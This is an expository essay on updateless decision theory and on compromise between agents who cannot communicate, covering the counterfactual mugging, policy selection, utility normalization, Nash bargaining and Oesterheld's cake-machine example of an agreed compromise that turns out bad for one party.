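# Updateless decision-making and compromises that turn out bad for oneself

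## Deciding by a plan made before the facts are known

Updateless decision theory is a family of rules for choosing under uncertainty. An agent following one of these rules works out which complete plan looked best before it learned anything about its situation, then carries out the part that fits what it has since observed. Under most other decision theories, the agent makes each choice afresh, using everything it knows at the time. The two approaches usually lead to the same act. They differ when the best plan accepts a loss in some situations in exchange for a larger gain in others, because an agent facing the loss can see that the gain occurs only in situations other than its own.

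Before the facts are known, two parties with different goals may both expect to do better by compromising, with each serving a mixture of the two goals. If one of them later learns that the mixture favours the other, it has to decide whether to keep serving the mixture. This question is hardest when the parties have never spoken, because no promise or contract binds them.

Wei Dai published the first version of the updateless rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) on LessWrong, an online discussion forum. *Timeline of decision theory* records that the name came later.

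### Expected utility, priors and policies

Decision theorists describe an agent by what it wants and what it believes. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent likes more. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability that the option leads to that outcome. If an agent values money at face value, a ticket with a one in four chance of $10 has an expected utility of 2.5. (Counting a dollar as one unit of utility is a simplification, since most people care less about their ten-thousandth dollar than about their first, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

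The prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns before it makes an observation. Updating means revising those probabilities in light of the observation. In the simplest case, the agent drops the possibilities that the observation rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. An updateful agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility under the revised probabilities.

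A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Carrying an umbrella is an action, while "carry it if the sky is grey, leave it at home if not" is a policy. In this example, choosing the whole policy in advance works out the same as choosing each action when the time comes. What a walker does under a grey sky doesn't affect how her clear days go, so the best policy combines the best action for grey skies with the best action for clear ones.

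### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in the average, and the prisoner's dilemma brings the disagreement out. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs for the player whose choice is on the left:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
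|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting brings one unit more. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, illustrated this with two strangers who trade by leaving bags for each other in a forest. If the other bag is full, a trader gains most by leaving an empty one, and if it is empty, at least she has given nothing away. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 unit each instead of the 2 each they would have got by cooperating.

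Now suppose the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, with the same decision procedure and information. In causal decision theory, an act's value lies in what it brings about. The agent's choice has no influence on the copy's, so the agent treats the probability that the copy cooperates as a fixed number *p*. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so the agent defects whatever *p* is. In evidential decision theory, an act's value lies in how good it would be to learn that one had done it, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) sums up as the act's "news value". Cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates too, and defecting is evidence that it defects. Cooperating is therefore worth 2 and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates.

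The evidential agent can cooperate even if its opponent is not a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein mention in a footnote an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent nine times out of ten. Against this opponent, the evidential agent values cooperating at 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, it cooperates as long as the chance of a match is above three in four. The causal agent still compares 2*p* with 2*p* + 1, so it defects.

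Philosophers have not settled which of the two is right. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that several prominent decision theorists defend defection even against a perfect copy. But evidential reasoning also has awkward results. They describe an evidential agent who pays a blackmailer because paying would be a sign that no scandal had happened, even though the payment does not prevent the scandal.

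In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) argued for cooperation in another way, which he called superrationality. Suppose that the players are equally able, that their problem is symmetric, and that each relies on reasoning alone. If reasoning leads to an answer at all, it leads them all to the same one, just as two schoolchildren who separately divide 507 by 13 both get 39. So the players will choose alike, and each should make the choice that is best if everyone makes it. Hofstadter insisted that this doesn't require one mind to influence another. He thought the argument held even if the other players' answers were already in sealed envelopes. A player who changes her mind changes her estimate of what the envelopes contain, but not their contents.

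Hofstadter also tested the idea on twenty friends, each of whom played one round against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the partner got nothing. Universal cooperation would have earned everyone $57 and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. I wouldn't call this a refutation, since the argument concerns people who rely on one another to reason in this way, and most of the friends evidently did not. But it is a warning that the premise rarely holds, even among clever people given the same letter. Demski, in an encyclopedia entry on superrationality, adds that Hofstadter never published a full theory. In symmetric games, the idea amounts to reasoning as if one controlled the other player's policy as well as one's own.

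### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) poses a problem in which a single agent has to coordinate between the two ways a coin might have fallen. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has come up tails.

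| Policy | Tails | Heads | Expected value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $4,950 is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. Once an agent has seen tails, the heads column has probability zero, and the agent can only lose $100 or lose nothing. Nesov designed the problem so that nothing else would make up for the loss. Omega will never come back, so paying earns no reputation, as it might if the muggings were repeated. He also supposed that the coin falls the same way in nearly every branch of a many-worlds universe, so almost no other version of the agent collects the prize.

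Causal and evidential agents disagreed about the copy, but both refuse to pay when Omega asks. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the coin toss. The evidential agent refuses because it already knows how the coin fell, so paying is no longer evidence of a better outcome.

Cooperating with a copy and paying Omega therefore rest on different features of an agent's reasoning. MacDermott and colleagues separate these features with a problem about two transparent boxes. One box always holds $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the other only if it foresaw that the agent, on seeing the million, would take that box alone. An evidential agent, who would cooperate with a copy, sees the million and takes both boxes. A causal reasoner who chose its decision rule without conditioning on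 what it saw would take only the box with the million. On their account, an agent is updateless if it leaves its observations out when computing expected utility. How its choice bears on the choices of similar agents is a separate question.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure as Nesov's problem, but with an ordinary opponent in place of Omega, the superhuman predictor. Alice loses more money the surer her opponent is that her card is high, so when she draws a low card she would like to show it. But if her policy is to show low cards, her opponent can tell that a hidden card is high. She loses 25 cents on average if she never shows her card, and 50 if she shows the low ones. She therefore does better on average by keeping low cards hidden, even though showing one would save her money once she has drawn it.

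### The updateless rule

Let $w$ stand for a possible world, $P(w)$ for its prior probability, $\pi$ for a policy, and $U(w,\pi)$ for the utility of what happens in world $w$ if the agent's policy is $\pi$. The updateless agent finds the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{w} P(w)\, U(w,\pi)$$

and, when it observes $o$, performs the action $\pi^*(o)$. The updateful agent performs the action that maximizes

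$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid o)\, U(w,a),$$

where $P(w \mid o)$ is the probability of $w$ after updating on $o$ and $U(w,a)$ is the utility of doing $a$ in $w$.

The observation changes the weights in the second formula, while in the first it only selects an entry from a plan the agent has already chosen. If each world's outcome depends only on the action taken in that world, as in the umbrella case, the first sum splits into a separate part for each observation, and both formulas give the same answer. The sum does not split this way in the counterfactual mugging, because the payoff on heads depends on the plan's entry for tails.

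*SUDT*, a LessWrong post that sets out a simplified version of the rule much like the one above, gives an example that shows how much the rule can demand. A coin has one chance in a thousand of landing heads, and Omega asks the agent to answer "heads" or "tails" only if it lands heads. If the agent then answers "heads", Omega secures a very good future for humanity, and if the agent answers "tails", Omega destroys the world. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have predicted the agent's answer, then secured the good future for "tails" or destroyed the world for "heads". A policy of answering "tails" gives the good future with probability 999/1000, so the updateless agent answers "tails", even when it knows the coin has landed heads and the world will end. *SUDT* defends this answer, arguing that updating is the right way to find out what the world is like, but that it is a mistake to use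 the updated probabilities to make the choice. The main objection to the rule is roughly that this answer is mad.

Dai wrote his version for an agent that is a computer program. The program receives an input containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output. Possible worlds are also programs, and some of them run the agent's program or a prediction of it. The agent considers what would happen across all these worlds if it returned each possible output on that input. In the mugging, the agent runs in one branch and Omega's prediction of it runs in the other, so the output "give $100" makes a difference in both. The agent never sets the probability of the other branch to zero.

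This first version was flawed because it still chose one output at a time. Suppose that Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must pick A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if they pick differently and nothing if they pick the same. If copy 1 assumes that copy 2 will make the same choice, both options look worthless. If it assumes that copy 2 will make the opposite choice, both options look worth $10, so it may as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so neither gets anything.

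Dai fixed this by having the agent choose the whole mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at its input. Two of the four possible mappings, "A for 1, B for 2" and the reverse, earn the money. Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie in the same way, then each looks up the output for its own number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions. In the earlier one, the agent computes an expected utility for each output given its input. In the later one, it computes an expected utility for each mapping *f*, picks the best, and returns the output that mapping gives for its input. Soares and Fallenstein call this approach policy selection.

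The repair matters for compromises because the parties to one often have to do different things. Copies can easily settle on a single plan because they share both their program and their goals, but agents who want different things need some further way to agree on one. *Embedded Agency* notes that the rule also assumes the earlier self can foresee every situation it might face. This is not a problem in theory, where the prior contains all the possibilities from the start, but it is a demanding assumption for a real agent.

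### Learning, binding oneself, and acting as if bound

Despite its name, an updateless agent still learns from evidence, and Dai included an example to make this clear. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An updateless agent follows this policy because it is the plan that looks best before any ball is drawn, so the agent tracks the evidence as closely as any Bayesian would.

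More generally, an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, unless somebody else penalizes it for knowing. It can always choose a policy that ignores a new observation, so access to the observation cannot make the best policy worse. An updateful agent, however, may have a reason to avoid information. Suppose an evidential agent in Nesov's game must answer before it hears how the coin fell. It agrees to pay on tails, since agreeing is a sign that Omega predicted as much, and it expects $4,950. If it hears the result first, it will refuse on tails, and because Omega will foresee this, the agent can expect nothing. It would therefore give up almost $4,950 to avoid hearing the result first. An updateless agent fixes in advance how its actions will depend on what it learns. A poor prior may lead it to fix this badly, but that is a different problem from ignorance.

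Precommitment, by contrast, is an act done in advance that binds one's later choice. Nesov gives the example of a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. The contract changes the payoffs, so even an updateful agent pays Omega $100 to avoid losing $1,000. But the agent has to know about the game before the toss to sign such a contract. Nesov's agent does not, so it faces no penalty for refusing.

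An updateless agent pays anyway, as if it had bound itself to do so, because paying is part of the plan with the highest value under the prior. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes this as "cooperating with your past self" and treats it as a consideration separate from decision theory proper, which its author expects people to find less absurd. The two sides dispute whether it is a good enough reason to give up $100.

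One of Hofstadter's puzzles shows how the three ideas differ. Twenty people who cannot communicate may each send in their name for a prize of a billion dollars, which goes to the sender only if exactly one name arrives. If they all reason alike, nobody wins when they all send or all stay out. The best common plan is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send only on one particular face, which gives everyone a chance of just under 2 percent. Most will roll a different face and be tempted to send their names anyway. A player who does so has about a 38 percent chance of winning if the others stick to the plan, but nobody wins if the others think as she does. Hofstadter imagined a button that rolls the die and sends or withholds the name automatically, which would be a precommitment. He thought a superrational player would have no trouble holding back without one. A player who refused to look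 at her die could not follow the plan.

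## Compromise between similar reasoners who cannot talk

Hofstadter's players all faced the same choice, so each could look for the single act that would be best if everyone did it. Parties with different goals and resources usually have no such act. Oesterheld (2017) extended superrationality to them in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. His parties are civilizations in a universe so large that most of them can never affect one another, though some of their members presumably think about decisions in similar ways. One party might care only about reducing suffering and live where little suffering is left. Another might care about art and live in a world full of both art and suffering. Each could do a lot for the other's goal while giving up little of its own. If their decisions correlate, one party's choice to help is evidence that the other helps too.

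Suppose that $n$ agents in symmetrical situations always decide alike, and that each can produce either $b_{\text{own}}$ units of utility for itself or $b_{\text{other}}$ units for each of $k$ agents picked at random. If they all help, each agent has a $k/n$ chance of benefiting from each of the $n$ decisions, so it expects $k\,b_{\text{other}}$ in total. Helping others is therefore better for each agent than helping itself whenever $k\,b_{\text{other}} > b_{\text{own}}$. With $k = 1$, an agent should give up 10 units for itself to produce 11 for a stranger. Oesterheld grants that perfect symmetry is unrealistic, and he devised his theory of compromise for cases that lack it.

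### A shared goal in place of a shared act

In one of his examples, three players own different cakes and like different flavours. They reason alike and cannot communicate, but each can send cake to the others.

| Player | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake | Starts with | Utility at the start | Utility after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 3 | 5 |
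| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 2 |

In the exchange, player 1 ends up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry, and player 3 with two vanilla. Everyone gains, but infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone. So a player who sends player 2 a slice of strawberry cake can't tell how much vanilla this gives her reason to expect in return.

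Oesterheld's solution is for the parties to share a criterion. Each replaces its own utility function with a compromise utility function $u^*$, works out which combination of everyone's actions would maximize it, and carries out its own part, so their actions may look quite different. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR stands for "multiverse-wide superrationality"), from CLR, a research group concerned with reducing suffering, likewise holds that the parties are similar in the general problem they face. They all have reason to pick whichever procedure produces the largest gains if everyone follows it, even if following it means that each does something different.

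A modest condition narrows down what $u^*$ can be. Whenever every party likes one prospect at least as much as another, $u^*$ should rank it at least as high. By a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, $u^*$ is then equivalent to a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions:

$$u^* = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ determine how much each party's utility counts. The theorem does not specify them, and it allows a party to put all the weight on its own utility, which would not be a compromise.

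Maximizing this sum would still be hard if the effect of each action depended on what distant parties were doing. Oesterheld mostly considers utility functions that split into a separate contribution from each party, $u_i(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \sum_j u_{i,j}(a_j)$, where $a_j$ is what party $j$ does. Each party can then maximize $u^*$ in its own surroundings without considering what the others do. This is a natural assumption for parties too far apart to interact, but it doesn't fit every goal. Someone who wants at least one proof of a certain theorem to exist somewhere gains nothing from a second proof, so the value of working on it depends on whether others are working on it too.

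### Why the weights have to match

A party might be tempted to compromise a little but still give its own utility more weight than the other's. Suppose Ann and Ben can each keep 10 units of utility or give the other 12.

| Weights they use | What they do | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts own utility 3, the other's 2 | Both keep | 10 | 10 |
| Both count the two utilities equally | Both give | 12 | 12 |
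| Both count Ann's utility 3, Ben's 2 | Ann keeps, Ben gives | 22 | 0 |

In the first row, Ann compares 3 × 10 = 30 with 2 × 12 = 24 and keeps. Ben does the same, and each misses out on 2 units. This outcome is not Pareto optimal, meaning that another outcome would make one of them better off and neither worse off. The outcomes in the other two rows are Pareto optimal. The last one is terrible for Ben, but any change that helped him would make Ann worse off. So common weights lead to Pareto optimal outcomes, but they don't by themselves make a compromise worth joining.

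Oesterheld was only moderately confident that biased weights always waste something, and he had no formal proof. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives one for utility functions that split into separate contributions from each party. If all parties maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities, with positive weights, the outcome is Pareto optimal. The contributions don't affect one another, so the total is as large as it can be when each party maximizes its own contribution. Any change that helped someone and hurt nobody would increase the total, so no such change is possible.

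The converse requires options that vary smoothly, as when a party can divide a budget in any proportion. A party's weights then determine how much of its own utility it will give up to help another. If Ann gives her own utility a weight of 3 and Ben's a weight of 2, she keeps helping Ben until giving up another 2 units of her own would bring him only 3. If Ben favors himself to the same degree, he stops helping Ann at the same rate. If both went slightly further, each would gain about 3 units for every 2 they gave up. A trade that benefits both remains possible whenever two parties' weights differ. When options are discrete, as in the table, a small bias can be harmless. Ann and Ben both still give as long as each weights their own utility less than 1.2 times as much as the other's.

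Even when everyone uses the same weights, more than one outcome can maximise the weighted sum, as the example of the three cake players shows. Their exchange was not quite Pareto optimal, since player 1 could still swap her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes. She would go from 5 to 6, and player 3, who likes both flavours equally, would stay at 2. With weights of 2, 1 and 4, the resulting division maximises the weighted sum at 24, but so does giving all six cakes to player 3. Under weights that avoid such ties, each flavour goes entirely to one player, so with two flavours and three players, at least one player gets nothing. Oesterheld concludes that no weights reliably benefit all three. Treutlein thinks that such ties are unlikely in practice, because they require straight stretches in the range of what different parties can achieve to line up exactly.

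### Equal weights on what scale?

Harsanyi favoured counting everyone equally, and someone who did not yet know which party she would turn out to be would seem to have good reason to agree. But "equally" has no meaning until the parties' utilities have a common unit. If $u$ correctly records an agent's preferences, including those among gambles, then so does $100u$. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) illustrates this with the claim that the difference between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the difference between beer and vodka for Bob. Nothing in their two utility functions gives that claim meaning.

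The scale used for each player's utility can determine who gets the cakes. With $s$ strawberry and $v$ vanilla cakes, the second cake player's utility was $4s + v$. Rewriting it as $400s + 100v$ doesn't change his own choices, but maximizing an unweighted sum of utilities would then give him every cake. Choosing the scales therefore amounts to choosing the weights.

A common way to choose them is range normalization, which sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. This works only for utility functions with upper and lower limits. Oesterheld gives two cases in which a party would have no reason to accept the result. In one, a millionaire compromises with a beggar. Because their wishes get equal weight, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's goals and gets very little back.

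The other case involves two parties with equal resources. One cares most about a state of affairs that is hardly ever attainable, and everything else matters little to it by comparison. The other divides outcomes into good and bad. On an ordinary day, the choice might be between raising the first party's normalized utility by 0.005 and raising the second party's chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.1 to its normalized utility. The second party's gain is twenty times larger, so maximizing the sum favours it almost every day. The first party gets comparable influence only on the rare days when its favourite state is attainable.

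These cases matter especially for parties who rely on correlation. If a party adopts range normalization because it sees that it will benefit, its choice is poor evidence that parties who would do badly under the rule are adopting it too, since they don't share its reason. CLR uses the term "superrationalizing" for a related mistake, in which a party follows a different rule from the one it believes it is following. For example, a party with popular goals might reason crudely about the compromise and expect everyone else to do the same. But it was tempted to reason crudely because doing so favors popular goals, and parties with unusual goals have no such temptation.

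Variance normalization scales the utility functions so that each varies by the same amount across possible outcomes. A party that is hard to benefit gets a larger weight, so rare opportunities to do a lot for it count heavily. This helps with Oesterheld's second case, and he considered the approach promising. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that it is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. According to Treutlein, their result relies on fairly strong assumptions of ignorance, under which every party is equally likely to change which option comes out best.

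An equal say doesn't guarantee a gain, though. Treutlein constructs a game in which two players each have two actions:

| Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish | Alternative | −3 | −1 |
| Alternative | Selfish | −1 | 3 |
| Alternative | Alternative | −4 | 2 |

If all four outcomes count as equally likely, the two utilities have the same variance, so normalizing doesn't change their relative scale. The sum is highest in the third row, where player 1 gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have had without a compromise.

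This example is not entirely convincing, because player 1 can get at most 0 in this game, so no compromise could have helped her. Elsewhere, Treutlein excludes such games by assuming that everyone can gain. The millionaire is a better example. If her utility and the beggar's have equal variance, variance normalization gives them equal weight, regardless of who brought the money.

### Equal gains, compared with what?

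Oesterheld's own criterion, which he labels Assumption B, applies to the gains directly. The expected gains from adopting $u^*$ should be the same for every party. In its simplest form, the gain for party $i$ is

$$E[u_i \mid \text{everyone adopts } u^*] - E[u_i \mid \text{no compromise}],$$

where $E$ stands for expected utility. The weights should be whichever ones make this difference equal for everybody. Equal gains still presuppose a common unit, so the problem of scale hasn't gone away. But a poor choice of unit does less damage here. It changes how the parties share the gains, whereas under an unweighted sum it could leave a party with a loss.

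Oesterheld is unsure whether "no compromise" is the right baseline to subtract. One alternative is to compare what a party can expect, under its own decision theory, if it cooperates and if it defects, but he notes that these expectations are difficult to calculate. Another is to compare the full compromise with one among all the parties except $i$. On this measure, a party with very common goals gains almost nothing by joining, because others who share its goals are already taking part. To give such parties a reason to join, Oesterheld suggests making gains proportional to the resources that the supporters of each set of goals bring. He leaves open how to measure resources, and he suspects but does not prove that suitable weights exist under fairly general conditions.

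### Choosing the outcome by bargaining

Treutlein first selects an outcome that every party has reason to accept, then works out which weights would produce it. Normalizing utilities first and hoping for an acceptable outcome seems backwards to him, because rational parties will not join a compromise from which they expect to lose.

He models the choice as a bargaining problem, which consists of a set of feasible outcomes and a disagreement point $d$, where $d_i$ is what party $i$ gets if there is no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the feasible outcome $x$ that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that point:

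$$\max_{x} \prod_i (x_i - d_i), \qquad x_i \ge d_i \text{ for every } i.$$

Nobody ends up below the disagreement point. The units of utility don't affect which outcome is chosen, because multiplying one party's utility by 100 multiplies every product by 100, so the same outcome still has the largest product.

In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility equals the number of units the two spend on her. Bob's has diminishing returns, and he gets $\sqrt{2y}$ from each person who spends $y$ units on him. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. At the Nash solution, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob, and Bob spends about 3.15 on Alice. Her utility rises to about 11.31 and his to about 3.84. Both would reach this outcome by maximizing a common sum in which a unit of Bob's utility counts about 1.92 times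 as much as a unit of Alice's.

So bargaining also ends in a weighted sum. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on ways of adding up utility functions, classes the Nash solution as a "collective" normalization because the weight on Bob's utility depends on what Alice can do and wants, as well as on Bob himself. Range and variance normalization, by contrast, set each party's scale from its own utility function alone.

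Treutlein models parties who never meet as if they bargained. His main defence is that each of them has to settle on some compromise, and that a party's choice is better evidence about the others if the solution is one they would all find. The Nash solution is simple and follows from a short list of plausible requirements, including Pareto optimality, independence from the choice of units, and equal treatment of the players. It is also the limiting result of a standard model in which two bargainers take turns making offers. A rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. Treutlein thinks others are less likely to find this one, partly because economists have written much more about Nash's. He admits that some of this attention may be due to Nash's fame, which would give reasoners elsewhere in the universe little reason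 to choose his solution.

The disagreement point raises the same difficulty as the baseline in Assumption B. The natural choice is the outcome in which everyone pursues only their own goals. Nash also considered a version in which players choose their disagreement actions to strengthen their bargaining position. Treutlein works out a game where this leaves one player with 2.75, less than the 3 that player would get if both pursued only their own goals. He doubts that threats should matter between parties who cannot communicate, but he leaves the question open.

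Groups can also have reason to break away. In another of his games, three players each get 3 on their own, and players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. The Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 4.33 each and player 3, who can do little for either of them, 5.67, so players 1 and 2 would do better to leave player 3 out.

### What the parties know when they set the weights

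Distant parties would not know one another's goals or options, so Treutlein also builds a version with incomplete information. Each of $n$ players has a type, which covers both what it wants and what it can do. A player knows its own type and has probabilities for everyone else's. Let $\alpha_{t',t}$ be the utility that a player of type $t'$ produces for one of type $t$. A player of type $t$ then expects

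$$\alpha_{t,t} + (n-1)\sum_{t'} p(t' \mid t)\,\alpha_{t',t},$$

where $p(t' \mid t)$ is the probability it gives to another player's being of type $t'$. With many players, nearly everything depends on the second term, which is what the others do. The bargaining solution is again a product of gains, but each type's gain now has its prior probability as an exponent, so commoner types count for more.

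A player who thinks that most others share its goals has less to gain from a compromise, sometimes much less. In a model with two types whose utilities grow with the square root of the resources spent on them, Treutlein's formula puts the gains at 41 percent if players expect half of the others to be of their own type, and at 5 percent if they expect three quarters to be. With logarithmic utilities and a billion units of resources, the gains are 93 and 30 percent.

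New information about the other parties can therefore change how much one gains from a compromise, and so can information about oneself. Suppose the millionaire and the beggar could settle their weights before either knew who would be rich. One of them will have 100 units of money and the other none, and each gets utility equal to the square root of the money that goes to its goals. Without a compromise, each expects half of $\sqrt{100}$, which is 5. With equal weights, they split the money and get $\sqrt{50}$ each, or about 7.07, so both expect to gain. Once they know who is rich, the same weights give the millionaire 2.93 less utility than having no compromise.

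Setting new weights at each step may also have drawbacks. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson studies a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true, a case formally similar to one with several parties. He argues that variance normalization can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously.

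Treutlein requires a compromise to benefit each party given its beliefs. He applies this even to updateless agents, who still have a prior by which to judge a trade. He also assumes that the parties can commit to the compromise and won't revise it after learning more. He thinks this is plausible if they never learn enough to matter. Oesterheld considers a case in which what they learn does matter. Two parties can settle their weights before they find out which flavour of cake a machine makes.

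## How a fair compromise comes to harm one of its parties

### The cake machine

In Oesterheld's example, two agents will share control of a distant machine that makes cake. On day one, they know that each will receive two buttons on day two and can press only one. The first button sends cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20 percent more to the other agent. The machine makes a single flavour, and the agents won't learn which until the buttons arrive. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. They cannot communicate, but they reason about compromises in exactly the same way, so they can settle on a compromise utility function on day one.

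Suppose that the two flavours are equally likely. The agents' situations then mirror each other, and Oesterheld finds it reasonable to weight them equally. If $s$ and $v$ stand for the strawberry and vanilla cake each agent receives, then

$$u_1 = 2s_1 + v_1, \qquad u_2 = s_2 + 2v_2, \qquad u^* = u_1 + u_2.$$

The symmetry also settles how to scale the two utility functions relative to each other. Swapping the flavours would turn each agent's problem into the other's, so there is no reason to multiply only one of the functions by 100.

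On day two, the agents learn that the machine makes vanilla. Under the early compromise, they keep the weights they set before they knew the flavour. Oesterheld calls such weights updateless. Let the smaller amount of cake be 1 unit, so that each agent can keep 1 unit or send 1.2. Agent 1 sends its cake because 1.2 units are worth 2.4 to agent 2, while 1 unit is worth only 1 to agent 1. Agent 2 keeps its cake because 1 unit is worth 2 to agent 2, while 1.2 units are worth only 1.2 to agent 1. Agent 2 therefore ends up with all the cake.

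He suggests that $2u_1 + u_2$ might be the more natural function to choose on day two. Under this late compromise, agent 1 still sends its cake, because 2.4 is more than 2 × 1. But agent 2 now sends its cake too, because the 1.2 units it could send count as 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, which is more than the 2 it gets from keeping the cake.

| With vanilla | Agent 1's cake | Agent 2's cake | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility |
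|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | Keeps 1 | Keeps 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Early compromise (weights 1 and 1) | Sends 1.2 | Keeps 1 | 0 | (1 + 1.2) × 2 = 4.4 |
| Late compromise (weights 2 and 1) | Sends 1.2 | Sends 1.2 | 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 | 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 |

The late weights can differ somewhat from 2 and 1. Both agents send their cake as long as agent 1's utility counts between 1⅔ and 2.4 times as much as agent 2's. Below that range, agent 2 gets all the cake, and above it, agent 1 gets it all.

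If the machine had made strawberry, the two agents would have changed places. Each agent's prospects on day one are therefore the same:

| | Flavour it likes less | Flavour it likes more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1 | 2 | (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5 |
| Early compromise | 0 | 4.4 | (0 + 4.4) / 2 = 2.2 |
| Late compromise | 1.2 | 2.4 | (1.2 + 2.4) / 2 = 1.8 |

On day one, both agents like the early compromise best and no compromise least. Each can see this from its own averages, without comparing its utility with the other's. After the news about vanilla, agent 2 ranks the three arrangements as before, but the early compromise is now the worst for agent 1. Oesterheld concludes that both agents would prefer to precommit to the equal weights on day one, even though each has a good chance of losing by it.

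On day two, agent 1 is in a similar position to the agent in the counterfactual mugging who has seen the coin land tails. Compared with having no compromise, the early plan leaves it 1 worse off with vanilla and would have left it 2.4 better off with strawberry. These terms are much less generous than Omega's offer of $10,000 against $100. But agent 1's sacrifice benefits someone in the world where agent 1 makes it, whereas Omega has no use for the $100.

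These averages hold only if utility grows in proportion to cake. Suppose instead that each agent's utility were the square root of the figures above. Getting everything half the time would then be worth about 1.05 on average, less than the 1.21 without a compromise. But two agents who weighted each other equally would no longer choose that gamble. They would both send their cake whatever the flavour, so the early and late compromises would be the same.

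### When the early compromise is better in advance

Oesterheld gives only this one set of numbers. The general condition below is derived from his set-up and does not appear in his paper.

Each agent values its preferred flavour $t$ times as much as the other flavour, where $t$ is the taste ratio. For each unit of cake an agent could keep, it can send $m$ units instead, where $m$ is the transfer factor. Both $t$ and $m$ are greater than 1, and in the example $t = 2$ and $m = 1.2$. The favoured agent is the one who prefers whichever flavour the machine turns out to make.

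| | Other agent | Favoured agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | $1$ | $t$ | $(1+t)/2$ |
| Late compromise | $m$ | $mt$ | $m(1+t)/2$ |
| Early compromise if $t > m$ | $0$ | $(1+m)t$ | $(1+m)t/2$ |
| Early compromise if $t < m$ | $m$ | $mt$ | $m(1+t)/2$ |

Under equal weights, the favoured agent compares a unit worth $t$ to itself with $m$ units worth 1 each to the other agent. It keeps its cake when $t$ exceeds $m$. In that case, the early compromise beats the late one in advance by

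$$\frac{(1+m)t}{2} - \frac{m(1+t)}{2} = \frac{t-m}{2},$$

which is 0.4 in the example. When $t$ is less than $m$, the favoured agent sends its cake under either set of weights, and the two compromises coincide. So the early compromise is better in advance exactly when the favoured agent keeps its own cake.

The two conditions match because the compromises differ only in which button the favoured agent presses; the other agent sends its cake in both. If the favoured agent keeps its cake, it gains $t$ and the other loses $m$, and on day one each agent is equally likely to be the favoured one. CLR explains the appeal of updateless compromise similarly, as a bargain in which the gains from being lucky outweigh the losses from being unlucky.

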